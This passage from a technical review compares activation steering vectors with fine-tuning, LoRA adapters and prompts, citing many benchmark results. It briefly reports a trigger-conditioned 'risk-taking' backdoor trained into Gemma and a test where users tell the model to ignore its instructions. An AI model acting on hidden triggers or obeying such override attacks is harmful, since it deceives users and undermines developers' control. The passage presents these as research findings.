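where Δn is the change in the neuron values that comes from updating W_g and W_u. If a developer leaves the weights alone and instead adds Δh to the block's input, the output changes by approximately W_d Δn′, where Δn′ comes from W_gΔh and W_uΔh. Steering can therefore copy the updates to W_g and W_u, provided that a single vector Δh makes W_gΔh close to (ΔW_g)h and W_uΔh close to (ΔW_u)h. It has no counterpart to (ΔW_d)n, the effect of training the output matrix, because anything added before the block still has to pass through the old W_d. If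 W_d could write only along the first dimension of a two-dimensional stream, training could teach it to write along the second dimension, but no change to its input could.

It is less clear how much this matters in a real model. A feed-forward block usually has several times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so W_d can probably write in every direction, and a suitable Δh may exist for any one token. But Adila and Cooper point out in *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning* that the match has to hold for every token. A fixed vector can't supply a different Δh for each token.

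Steering after the feed-forward block avoids the problem, since a flexible enough intervention can add whatever training would have changed. The remaining question is what the intervention can take as its input. The stream also travels around the block, along a path called the skip connection, and then joins the block's output. Adila and Cooper give the extreme case in which W_d is zero. The feed-forward output is then always zero, so an adapter that computes its addition from that output can only add the same vector every time. An adapter placed after the skip connection still receives the whole stream, including what the attention heads contributed.

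Adila and colleagues call this position post-block. In a Llama model, they found that the feed-forward output was 40% to 70% of the size of the full block output, depending on the layer. This compares outputs, so it is only a rough guide to how much of a fine-tuning update an adapter would miss. In a standard transformer, a fixed vector has the same effect at either position because it is added to the same sum. Only interventions that depend on the input benefit from the later position.

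Their own method is of that kind. After every layer it replaces the stream h with

h + W₂φ(W₁h)

where W₁ squeezes the stream into a few numbers, eight in the main experiments, and W₂ expands them again. Those experiments used the linear version, which leaves out φ and so adds W₂W₁h, a LoRA-shaped update applied to the stream itself. They trained it on six tasks that covered commonsense, science and mathematics questions and operations on long nested lists. This is the adapter behind the average gap of 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points from full fine-tuning, with about 0.04% of the parameters trained. They also tested a version with one trained but fixed vector per layer. For three of their four models, the average differences from full fine-tuning, in percentage points, were as follows.

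| Model | LoRA | Post-block adapter | Fixed vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | −2.2 | −0.2 | −2.6 |
| Gemma 3-1B | −1.7 | −0.7 | −4.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.8 | −0.9 | −3.4 |

The headline result applies to trained, input-dependent adapters, not to steering vectors in the usual sense. Fixed vectors in the same positions did clearly worse. On the list task with Qwen3-4B, full fine-tuning scored 77.1%, the post-block adapter 74.0% and the fixed vectors 65.3%. The adapter beat LoRA on both small models, with about a tenth as many parameters, but lost to it on Qwen3-4B.

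There are also changes that neither a post-block adapter nor a weight update can make alone. In a simple example from Adila and colleagues, a block adds F(x) to a number x, where F(x) is x when x is positive and zero otherwise. The block's output is then 2x for positive inputs and x for negative ones. Suppose the aim is to double the output for negative inputs and leave it unchanged for positive ones. Linear steering multiplies the whole sum x + F(x), so it would double both. Reweighting F has no effect on negative inputs, where F is zero. A model that can adjust x and F(x) separately can make this change, which is why Adila and colleagues also train both kinds of change together.

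Similar accuracy does not prove that two methods make the same change inside the model. For each token, Adila and Cooper computed the exact difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's. By definition, adding that difference turns the original model into the fine-tuned one. When they added its best linear approximation instead, the resulting model matched the fine-tuned model's output probabilities about as closely as ReFT, an older trained steering method, and often less closely. Yet linear adapters that they trained directly on the tasks came close to fine-tuning in accuracy, so these adapters may change the model differently from fine-tuning.

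### When training learns little more than a vector

The change a LoRA makes can depend on the input, but whether it does has to be tested by experiment. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied training that has surprisingly broad effects. For example, they trained the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to choose the risky option in many invented scenarios, without ever labelling an option as risky. The trained model could then identify itself as a risk-taker. Using training examples to answer very different questions in this way is called out-of-context reasoning.

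A LoRA on one well-chosen feed-forward layer worked as well on this task as a LoRA on every layer, and a single layer is easy to inspect. Wang and colleagues recorded the vectors this LoRA added at 20 tokens of a training example and at 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly every pair of vectors had a cosine similarity with an absolute value close to 1, so although the LoRA had rank 64, the vectors it added lay almost along a single line.

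That alone does not make it a steering vector, because absolute cosine similarity ignores both length and sign. The LoRA in the small example adds (2, 1), (6, 3) or (−2, −1), depending on the input, and those vectors would pass the same test. The more convincing tests used fixed vectors. In one task, the model had to work out what a Python function does from examples of its inputs and outputs, with a codename in place of the function's name. Wang and colleagues extracted the LoRA's average direction and added it as a constant. In early layers this could match the LoRA, but the results varied more and generalised less well. Vectors they trained from scratch matched or beat the LoRA on the tasks about risk, functions and disguised city names. For functions and cities, they chose where the vector applied, adding it only at the codename.

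They also trained the model to take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger. With a constant vector added at the last token of every prompt, the model followed this rule almost perfectly on new examples, even though it seems impossible for a constant vector to learn a conditional rule. Their preliminary explanation is that the vector changes which earlier tokens the last token attends to, so that the frozen model's own attention picks up the trigger when there is one. When they restored the original model's queries, the vectors with which a token selects what to attend to, the trigger stopped working. However, the model could not report that it had such a trigger with either the vector or the LoRA, so it failed the actual test of out-of-context reasoning.

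*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* provides evidence on a larger scale, though from image and video models. The researchers took eight publicly released models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning, for goals such as legible text inside an image. They froze the original version of each model, added a vector after every block, and adjusted the vectors to match the trained model's output, without using the reward. The vectors were the same for every prompt and image token, but could differ between, for example, early and late steps of generation. On the six image models, the vectors recovered between 90.0% and 96.3% of the reward gain.

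Several controls suggest that this result is not just an artifact of the reward score. People who compared the images rated those made with the vectors about as highly as those from the trained models. The vectors also reproduced a side effect of one model's training, a drop in a measure of colour variation, which fell to 55% of its original value in the trained model and 54% with the vectors. The researchers also trained vectors from zero with reinforcement learning, with no finished model to copy, and obtained 104.6% and 103.6% of the gains of two of the trained models.

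They then traced how a constant vector can help with prompts that ask for different words. In these models, image tokens gather information from the prompt through attention. When the researchers replaced that information with its unsteered version, the vectors kept only 20.5% of their gain in text rendering, and the fully trained model kept 26.4% of its gain. Both methods seem to act mainly by changing what the image tokens take from the prompt, with the frozen model handling the details specific to each prompt. The result does not cover training in general, because all eight models were trained with the same broad family of reinforcement learning methods and the vectors were less successful at copying training on new faces.

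For language models, the closest counterpart is *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025), which used reinforcement learning to train one fixed vector per layer on mathematics problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer in the required format and 0 otherwise. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the vectors raised the score of the instruction-following version of Llama 3.1-8B from 66.0% to 87.2%, the same score as full training. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics, full training reached 86.5%, a LoRA 85.4% and the vectors 79.9%. The 5.5-point gap between the LoRA and the vectors is probably a fair measure of how much it helps here to let the change depend on the input.

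Sinii and colleagues conclude that the training strengthens reasoning the model could already do. Their data fit this conclusion, but part of the gain may simply come from better answer formatting. The plain version of Llama 3.1-8B scored 70.4% with the vectors and 1.1% before training, which is low enough to suggest that it often did not present its answer as required.

Narrow training data may also explain why a constant vector is enough. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 models, each trained for a single purpose, such as believing a false fact about baking. The researchers compared each model with its original on the first few tokens of unrelated web text, where the training should hardly matter. They still found a constant shift in the activations, and steering with an amplified version of it made the model produce text resembling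 its training data. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the shift. The researchers suspect overfitting, since every training example shares a topic and a constant push towards it always helps. A fixed vector may therefore copy an adapter well only when the adapter was trained on one narrow behaviour.

### Turning a steering vector into a weight edit

Two methods from 2026 turn a steering vector into a rank-1 change to a weight matrix instead of storing it in a bias. Both make the vector's effect depend on the input without any training.

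Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, start from a mean-difference vector v for each attention and feed-forward block. They then edit each attention head and each feed-forward neuron separately. If W is the matrix with which such a component writes to the stream, the edit is

ΔW = λ v̂ k̂ᵀ

where v̂ is v scaled to length 1 and k̂ is Wᵀv scaled to length 1. The factor v̂ ensures that the edit changes the output only along the steering direction. The factor k̂ determines which inputs trigger it. For an input h, the product k̂ᵀh is proportional to the amount that the component already writes along v, so the edit multiplies that amount by a constant. If a head writes 0.5 along v at one token and nothing at the next, an edit that doubles its contribution gives 1 and 0. A steering vector would add the same amount at both tokens.

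The number λ sets the strength for each component. It is positive if the component's average output points along v, negative if it points the other way, and zero if the component has only a weak connection to v. The method therefore selects its own locations, as LoFiT and JoLA do, but by a formula. For refusing harmful requests and for truthfulness, it selected a few attention heads. For shortening reasoning, it selected many feed-forward neurons across many layers. Sun and colleagues report that, at equal performance on other tasks, the method outperforms the best steering method by 17.2% in safety, 9.8% in truthfulness and 12.2% in shortening reasoning.

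Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, aim to produce something that a developer can add and subtract like a task vector, without fine-tuning a model first. They use the singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into simple parts:

W = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each part measures how far the input points along vᵢ, multiplies the result by σᵢ, and writes it along uᵢ. The new edit keeps the input directions and their multipliers, but writes everything along the steering direction s̄:

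ΔW = s̄ (Σᵢ sign(μ·vᵢ) σᵢ vᵢ)ᵀ

Here μ is the average input to the layer, and the signs make sure that an average input moves the output towards s̄. The edit has the same overall size as W, so the strength α by which the developer multiplies it means roughly the same thing in every layer.

The formula guarantees the right direction only for the average input. Suppose a layer multiplies the first number of its input by 3 and the second by 1, and its average input is (1, −1). The expression in brackets is then (3, −1). For the average input, the edit adds 3 + 1 = 4 units along s̄. For the input (1, 3) it adds nothing, and for (0, 2) it adds −2, which is a push in the wrong direction.

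Perin and colleagues tested this on three unwanted traits, which they first amplified. Another language model scored each answer for the trait from 0 to 100. For each method, the researchers kept the strongest setting that left the answers coherent. The results for Llama 3.1-8B include ordinary task vectors from fine-tuned models for comparison.

| Trait | Unmodified | Steering | Steer2Edit | Training-free task vector | Fine-tuned task vector |
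|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 0.0 | 14.1 | 26.7 | 63.3 | 95.6 |
| Hallucination | 17.0 | 61.5 | 89.3 | 98.6 | 94.5 |
| Sycophancy | 3.6 | 63.9 | 81.4 | 94.6 | 89.6 |

The training-free vectors barely changed Llama's MMLU score, whereas Steer2Edit lowered it by four to five points. Steer2Edit was also less dependable on a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, where it raised sycophancy to 50.4, compared with 90.5 for plain steering and 89.8 for the training-free vector.

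Converting a steering vector into a weight edit can improve it, which would not happen if the two were the same change. To check whether the improvement came from better settings, Perin and colleagues applied both at the same layer of Llama with a range of strengths. The weight edit still gave a better balance between the trait and MMLU accuracy. They attribute this to storing the intervention in the weights. That can't be the whole explanation, because a vector stored in the bias is also in the weights and behaves exactly like steering. The difference more likely arises because the weight edit's effect depends on the input.

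### What the shared formula leaves open

The first-order comparison holds for small changes, but steering changes often aren't small. Raising x from 1 to 2 raises x² by 3, while the first-order estimate is 2. This change is ten times as large as the one in the earlier example, and the error is a hundred times as large. Kunda and colleagues derive a bound on the error of their adapter conversion that likewise grows with the square of the strength. Errors also pass through all the later layers, so a close match at one layer doesn't guarantee a close match in the generated text.

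Knowing that the two changes share a form also doesn't show how to find a good vector. In the image experiments, the researchers tried the usual method of averaging the difference in activations between the trained and the original model. For text rendering, the averaged vectors recovered 21.5% of the gain, while fitted vectors with the same form and number of parameters recovered 94.4%. The part of the fitted vectors at right angles to the averaged ones kept 96% of the fitted vectors' gain, so the problem with the averaged vectors was not just that they were too weak. Wang and colleagues found something similar in Gemma, where vectors from separate training runs had low cosine similarity with one another and with the obvious candidate, the activations for the real name minus those for the codename. Evidence that a good vector exists is therefore weak evidence that vectors computed by averaging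 will work well.

Changes can also interact when combined, a possibility the first-order analysis excludes by assumption. The feed-forward block multiplies two sets of numbers. Suppose one neuron's are 2 and 3, giving 6. An intervention that raises the 2 to 3 adds 3 to the product, and another that raises the 3 to 4 adds 2. Together they give 12, an increase of 6 instead of 5. The extra 1 is the product of the two changes, which a first-order estimate leaves out.

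The algebra of training-free task vectors likewise describes the matrices, not the model's answers. If two edits use the same average input μ, their sum is exactly the edit for the sum of the two steering directions. This is only approximately true with a separate μ for each trait, as in the experiments. Perin and colleagues therefore measured the combined effect directly. They prompted Llama to show each of the three traits and subtracted all three edits at once. The scores fell to 0.03 for evil, 1.5 for hallucination and 1.9 for sycophancy, compared with 17.1, 56.2 and 28.3 with combined ordinary steering vectors. Accuracy on GSM8K was 79.2% with the edits and 55.0% with the vectors.

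This was a fairly easy case because the traits overlap. Subtracting the hallucination edit alone had already reduced the evil score from 95.4 to 26.2. On Qwen, the three edits together also nearly eliminated the traits, but GSM8K accuracy fell from 78.5% to 69.6%, compared with 72.6% for the hallucination edit alone.

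## The case for keeping fine-tuning, adapters and prompts

A developer who combines ten steering vectors starts at a disadvantage if each one controls its behaviour less well than a prompt or an adapter would. Critics also argue that a fixed vector can bring out knowledge and skills a model already has but cannot supply what it lacks. The claim that single vectors give weaker control rests largely on one benchmark, AxBench, where newer steering methods have since overtaken prompting. The claim about knowledge holds up better, although a trained vector can store a limited number of new facts.

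### How AxBench scores a steered answer

Wu and colleagues built AxBench to compare how well steering, prompting and fine-tuning get a model to include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answer to an unrelated request. They tested 500 concepts for each of two layers in both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The training data for each concept contained 72 answers from GPT-4o mini that included the concept and 72 ordinary answers from the model under test.

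For the test they drew ten everyday instructions per concept. With the steering methods they tried 14 strengths, chose the best one on five of the instructions and scored the answers to the other five. A language model judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

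which also runs from 0 to 2. An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points gets 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, a little below its ordinary average of 1.67. An answer with 2, 2 and 0 points gets 0, although its ordinary average is 1.33. A fluent and relevant answer that never mentions the concept therefore earns nothing, and neither does a string of repeated words about the concept. Steering is exposed to both failures, because a weak push leaves the concept out and a strong one makes the model ignore the instruction.

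| Method | What it changes | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The input text | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Activations, with a trained edit that depends on the input | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | All weights | 0.68 | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Selected weight matrices | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, with a trained vector | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 |
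| Difference in means | Activations, with an averaged vector | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | Activations, with a vector from a ready-made dictionary | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 |

The full fine-tuning results cover only 20 concepts. The difference in means, the calculation behind CAA, scored about a quarter as high as prompting. On the smaller model, prompting was no better than LoReFT. Prompting's lead comes from the 9-billion-parameter model, which follows instructions better.

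The averaged vectors failed at steering even though they were excellent at recognising concepts. Given one text with the concept and one without, they ranked the text with the concept higher about 94% of the time. Linear probes recognised concepts equally well but scored only 0.098 for steering. ITI chooses its attention heads by probe accuracy, so these results are a reason to doubt that it picks the best places to intervene.

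However, AxBench tests a narrow range of behaviour. Its concepts come from automatic labels that, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. Getting a model to mention a bridge in every answer is a different task from making it brief or truthful.

### LoReFT and ReFT-r1

The runner-up, LoReFT, is itself an activation intervention. It belongs to a family called representation fine-tuning, or ReFT, which trains small edits to activations. LoReFT changes an activation h to

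h′ = h + (hW + b − hR)Rᵀ

The r columns of R are perpendicular directions, and hR measures how far h extends along each. The trained matrix W and vector b compute replacement amounts, and Rᵀ writes the difference between the new and old amounts back into the stream. If the stream had two dimensions and R picked out the first, LoReFT would replace the first number of h with one computed from both and leave the second unchanged. LoReFT makes this edit only at prompt tokens. The AxBench table is therefore a good argument against vectors that a developer computes by averaging, but a poor one against activation interventions in general.

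ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, trains a single vector w of length 1 to both detect and produce a concept. During training, each token with activation h gets a detection score, which is h·w if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The method averages the k highest scores in the text, multiplies w by that average, and adds the result to every token's activation. Suppose w is (0.6, 0.8), k is 2 and a text has three tokens with activations (5, 0), (0, 5) and (−5, 0). Their scores are 3, 4 and 0, so the method adds 3.5 times w, or (2.1, 2.8), to all three. Training adjusts w to make the example answers more probable, with a penalty on detection scores outside the top k. This penalty favors a w that gives positive scores only to the few tokens where the concept is present.

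After training, the developer uses w as an ordinary steering vector with a chosen strength. ReFT-r1 therefore has the same form at run time as the difference in means, but it scored more than twice as high. Wu and colleagues also trained vectors in the most direct way, simply to make the example answers more probable, and those scored 0.026, lower than the difference in means.

### Training the vector on preferences

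Later experiments showed that much of that failure was due to the training procedure. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) again trained vectors to make the example answers more probable, but varied the steering strength at random during training. The average score on the same four sets of concepts rose to 0.65.

They then replaced the training objective with their own, reference-free preference steering (RePS). Many preference methods penalise a model for moving far from its original behaviour. Wu, Yu and colleagues argue that this is a mistake for steering, because the original model would almost never give the wanted answers, such as programming advice that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge.

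1. **Pair the answers.** For each instruction, take one answer with the concept, y_c, and one without it, y. There are 72 pairs per concept.
2. **Steer towards the concept.** Add the vector w at a random positive strength and compute L₊, the average log-probability per token, for both answers. Training tries to increase β₊L₊(y_c) − L₊(y). The weight β₊ is at least 1 and grows when the unmodified model finds y_c much less likely than y, so the most unnatural answers get the most attention.
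3. **Remove the concept.** Subtract from each activation whatever part of it points along w, and compute the same averages, now called L₀. Training tries to increase β₋L₀(y) − L₀(y_c), where β₋ is the corresponding weight with the two answers exchanged.
4. **Combine the two.** Pass each difference through a function that maps it to a number between 0 and 1, and adjust w to raise the sum of the logarithms of the two results.

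Step 3 uses a projection to remove an activation's component along w. For example, with w = (2, 1) and an activation h = (3, 4), h·w is 10 and the squared length of w is 5, so the method subtracts 2w and leaves (−1, 2). It does not change activations that point away from w.

Wu, Yu and colleagues trained a steering vector, a LoRA and LoReFT with this objective, which allows a fairer comparison than the original benchmark. The vector acted at one layer, while the LoRA and LoReFT each had rank 4 and acted at four layers.

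| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 | 1.49 | 1.55 |
| Steering vector | 0.68 | 0.76 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| LoRA | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| LoReFT | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.44 |

The scores of the two Gemma-3 models are not directly comparable with the others because the researchers used 100 concepts for them and let them write longer answers. The methods can still be compared within each column, and prompting is the best on every model except the smallest. The LoRA beats the steering vector only on that smallest model, while the vector does better on models with 9 billion parameters or more. Each method had the same budget for finding good training settings, but Wu, Yu and colleagues caution that a longer search might improve the LoRA and LoReFT. LoReFT's collapse on the largest model looks more like a training failure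 than a limit of the method.

On this evidence, the case for prompts is stronger than the case for adapters. Prompts were also better at keeping a concept out of the answers, scoring 1.26 on the 27-billion-parameter model compared with 1.03 for a RePS vector. But when a user told the model to ignore its instructions, in a test with 20 formatting rules, the prompt's score on that model fell to 0.28 at best, while the vector scored 0.73. Larger models were more vulnerable to this attack on the prompt because they also follow the attacker's instructions better.

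Prompts have a practical advantage too, in that nobody has to choose a strength for them. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, point out that the search on AxBench takes hundreds of steered answers for every vector. They train the strength α together with the direction v instead. One training step changes their product αv by

Δα·v + α·Δv + Δα·Δv

and Bao and colleagues want each of the three terms to stay at a useful size as models get wider. They show that the learning rates of α and v must then move in opposite directions. If a model is four times as wide, for example, the rate for v should halve and the rate for α should double. A developer sets these rates once for a given layer and can then train any number of vectors without a search. Bao and colleagues also found that, with this training, adding the vector at only a few prompt tokens worked better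 on AxBench than adding it throughout the text.

### Steering with sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders could give a developer steering vectors for many behaviours without a separate training run for each. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as the sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary, often with 16,000 entries or more. Each entry is called a feature. The encoder computes how strongly each feature is present, and the decoder adds the features together in those amounts. To steer, the developer raises the amount of one feature before decoding. A single training run on unlabelled text thus produces thousands of candidate steering vectors, which a language model usually labels based on the texts in which each is active.

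These features came near the bottom on AxBench. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, trace much of the problem to the labels, because a feature that is active on a word need not make the model write about that word. When they amplified a feature that responds to the word "primary", the model repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". Amplifying a feature that promotes words for hair, by contrast, produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

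Arad and colleagues therefore give each feature an output score. They amplify the feature once on the neutral opening "In my experience," and measure how probable its associated words become. After they discarded features with an output score below 0.1, the rest had average benchmark scores of 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and 0.470 at layer 31, compared with 0.602 and 0.580 for LoRA in the original benchmark. Filtering produced only part of the improvement, since their unfiltered features scored 0.293 and 0.387, compared with the original 0.191 and 0.140. Filtering also reduces the number of concepts available for steering. In a sample from all layers, a threshold of only 0.01 removed about 60% of the features, and a developer who needed one of those concepts would have to find another method.

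Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply to AxBench more directly by replacing the labels. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball", and checked how well each feature's activity predicted each tag. They required at least 50 posts per tag, dropped features with very low output scores and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs for each site. They steered Gemma-2-9B with these features and chose each feature's strength by cross-validation, which repeatedly picks the strength using some of the answers and scores it on the rest.

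For several sites, the features scored about as well as the LoRA in the original benchmark, though below prompting. But Jørgensen and Hansen compared their features' scores on new topics with the LoRA's published score on the old concepts, and did not train a LoRA on the new topics. The old concepts were probably harder, since prompting also did better on the new topics. The result shows that poor labels had made sparse autoencoders look worse than they are, but it doesn't establish that they match an adapter on the same task. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

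### When steering overtook prompting

The two results that changed the ranking on AxBench came from training vectors at every layer. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte first measured how a prompt changes activations by running the same answer through a model with and without the instruction and subtracting one set of activations from the other. The instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas a steering vector shifts them equally at every token.

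They then trained a replacement for the prompt. At each layer, it adds a vector v multiplied by a gate, max(0, h·u + b). They trained u, b and v to bring the activations as close as possible to those the prompt had produced. The scores on the concepts for layer 20 were as follows.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoRA trained with RePS | 0.793 | 0.631 |
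| Steering vector at one layer, trained with RePS | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| Fixed vectors at every layer | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Gated vectors at every layer | 0.871 | 1.120 |

The gated vectors beat both the prompt and the LoRA on both models. Even without gates, vectors at every layer matched the prompt or came close. The original benchmark's conclusion that prompting outperforms all steering methods is therefore out of date.

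This is still weak evidence that developers can do without prompts. The gated vectors were trained on 72 examples per concept, while the prompt was written once and never revised. On the smaller model, the vectors' gain came from including more of the concept in the answers, which also became noticeably less relevant to the question. The method also needs a prompt to imitate, so developers still have to write the instruction, although they don't have to keep it in the context.

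Some instructions also include details that a single vector cannot represent. For example, some IFEval prompts request a particular number of sections, but a vector for "use several sections" does not specify how many. Across all 12 types of formatting instruction, the best steering method scored higher than prompting on two of four models and lower on the other two. The widest gap was on Gemma-2-9B, where prompting reached 85.7% and steering 71.9%. When the five types that take a number or a similar argument were excluded, one version of the gated vectors beat prompting on three of the four models. A developer could train a separate vector for each number of sections, but writing the number in the prompt is much easier.

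### One adapter for each domain

Adapters can also specialise a model for whole subjects, a use that steering research has rarely addressed. In *SemiAdapt-Instruct*, McGiff, Mekaoui and colleagues (2026) trained one LoRA for each domain in a collection of 509,174 instructions about medicine, finance, programming and other subjects. In their best-performing version, a small language model turned each instruction into a vector, called its embedding, and a clustering algorithm sorted the embeddings into 17 domains, including mathematical reasoning, clinical medicine and databases.

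At run time, the system compares the embedding of a new instruction with the average embedding of each group and loads the adapter for the closest group. This method picked the right group for 95.0% of test instructions. It doesn't use a trained router, which a new domain would make obsolete.

McGiff and colleagues scored answers from Mistral-7B with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. The domain adapters scored 0.431, compared with 0.428 for a single LoRA trained on all the data and 0.408 for full fine-tuning. When GPT-4o compared answers in pairs, with the right adapter chosen in advance, it preferred the domain adapters to the single LoRA 48.8% of the time, so the two were about equal in quality. The domain adapters had their largest gain in word overlap in mathematics, but GPT-4o preferred their answers there in only 44% of cases. McGiff and colleagues suspect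 that the mathematics adapter learned what such answers look like without getting more of them right.

Separate adapters are useful when the data change. McGiff and colleagues retrained only the adapter for algorithms and coding after adding 4,199 new examples. On held-out questions from the new source, its ROUGE-L rose from 0.454 to 0.553, compared with 0.442 for the single LoRA. This comparison gives the updated adapter an advantage, because the single LoRA was not trained on the new examples. The experiment still shows that a developer can update one domain and leave the other 16 unchanged, though the developer must store 17 adapters of 52 megabytes each instead of one.

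A set of steering vectors would be as modular as a set of adapters and much smaller, but McGiff and colleagues did not test one. Their system applies only one adapter at a time, so it does not address instructions that belong to two domains or users who want a medical answer in a particular tone.

### How much a fixed vector can teach

Gröger, Wen and Brbić made the missing comparison in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (November 2026). They trained one fixed vector per layer on each of 17 tasks and compared the results with a rank-8 LoRA and full fine-tuning, using 18 language models with up to 27 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for four of the more specialised tasks and for all 17.

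| Task | Unmodified | Fixed vectors | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal questions (CaseHOLD) | 50.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 | 66.5 |
| Medical questions (MedMCQA) | 50.8 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 52.9 |
| Graduate-level questions (SuperGPQA) | 20.5 | 27.7 | 27.0 | 23.6 |
| Algebra problems (AQuA-RAT) | 29.7 | 39.2 | 38.2 | 34.8 |
| All 17 tasks | 62.0 | 74.5 | 74.5 | 71.8 |

This is the strongest evidence against the need for domain adapters. On legal and medical questions, a fixed vector per layer did almost as well as an adapter with roughly a hundredth as many trained parameters. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the models already had the expertise and that adaptation only brings it into use.

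The equal scores may mean that neither method taught the models much. The LoRA training was short, and the tests were multiple-choice. Longer training on specialist documents could give an adapter knowledge that these tests would not reveal. Testing what a vector can store would require facts that could not have been in any model's pretraining data.

Gröger and colleagues created such facts by filling lookup tables with random entries. They trained the vectors on tables of different sizes and counted how many entries the models could reproduce. The models reproduced 99 of 100 entries and 216 of 300, but with larger tables the count fell, reaching 115 of 500. A rank-1 LoRA reproduced 95% of the 500. A fixed vector can therefore supply new knowledge, but its capacity in this test was only about 200 entries.

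The number of trained parameters is unlikely to limit how many table entries the fixed vectors can store. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) gives a capacity of 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained number for LoRA adapters on a very small model. The fixed vectors for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model contain about 43,000 numbers, which at 2 bits each would hold 86,000 bits. Even if every table entry took ten bits, 200 entries would need only 2,000. The more likely limit is that the vectors are the same for every input, so the frozen model has to produce 200 different answers from one constant change to its activations. When Gröger and colleagues made the LoRA's contributions constant too, by replacing them with their average, it kept 76% of its gain on a table of 100 entries but only 14% on a table of 500.

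Neither the vectors nor the LoRA could predict entries they had not been trained on, which is expected because the entries were random. After training on 8 of 26 keys, the vectors gave the right answer for 28% of prompts with a trained key and 0.1% of prompts with an untrained one. The LoRA scored 48% and 0%. Changing a behaviour differs from storing facts in this respect, since vectors trained to make a model answer in French or in bullet points also worked on new instructions.

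For knowledge in documents, prompting works clearly better than either the vectors or the LoRA. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, Gröger and colleagues trained both on a passage and then asked about it without showing the text. The vectors recovered 56% of the improvement from putting the passage in the prompt, and the LoRA 61%. On CoQA, a set of conversations about passages, they recovered 13% and 17%.

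Skills are harder to test, because it is rarely clear what a finished model can already do. Gröger and colleagues avoided this problem by using saved copies of OLMo-2-7B, an open model, from different stages of its original training. They tried to make each copy write in 42 non-Latin scripts, such as Thai. After 9 billion tokens of training, a LoRA succeeded with 40 to 42 scripts and fixed vectors with 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, the two methods did about equally well. A LoRA could therefore teach the early copy to write in scripts it had barely learned, while the vectors worked only once the model had learned them.

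A small adapter has limits, though. With either the vectors or the LoRA, OLMo checkpoints saved before 105 billion tokens of training did no better on science and specialist questions than always giving the most common answer.

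## The case for using activation interventions and training together

Training can teach a model things that a fixed steering vector cannot, but a developer can switch a vector on or off for each answer. It may therefore make sense to use both. A developer can train a weight update and an activation intervention together, steer the model only during training, or steer it after fine-tuning. So far, steering during training has produced the clearest gains.

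### Steering as a third form of adaptation

Ostermann and colleagues argue that steering is a third form of adaptation, alongside training and prompting. They define adaptation as any systematic method that reliably changes a model's behaviour to meet new requirements. They rate methods on eight criteria, and the table gives their ratings for four methods. "Steering" here means vectors that a developer computes from activation differences, as in CAA.

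| Criterion | Meaning | Prompting | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Stable effect across repeated runs and similar inputs | mixed | good | good | good |
| Generalisation | Effect carries over to settings absent from training | mixed | good | good | mixed |
| Specificity | Little change to other behaviour | mixed | poor | mixed | good |
| Compute efficiency | Little computation to learn and run | good | poor | good | good |
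| Data efficiency | Few examples needed | good | poor | mixed | good |
| Composability | Several adaptations work together | good | poor | good | mixed |
| Usability | Easy to apply and evaluate | good | poor | poor | mixed |
| Reversibility | Easy to undo | good | poor | good | good |

Reversibility is an advantage of steering over full fine-tuning but not over LoRA, since a developer can also remove an adapter. Steering rates higher than LoRA on specificity, although the evidence for that rating includes a 2% to 4% loss on MMLU with CAA.

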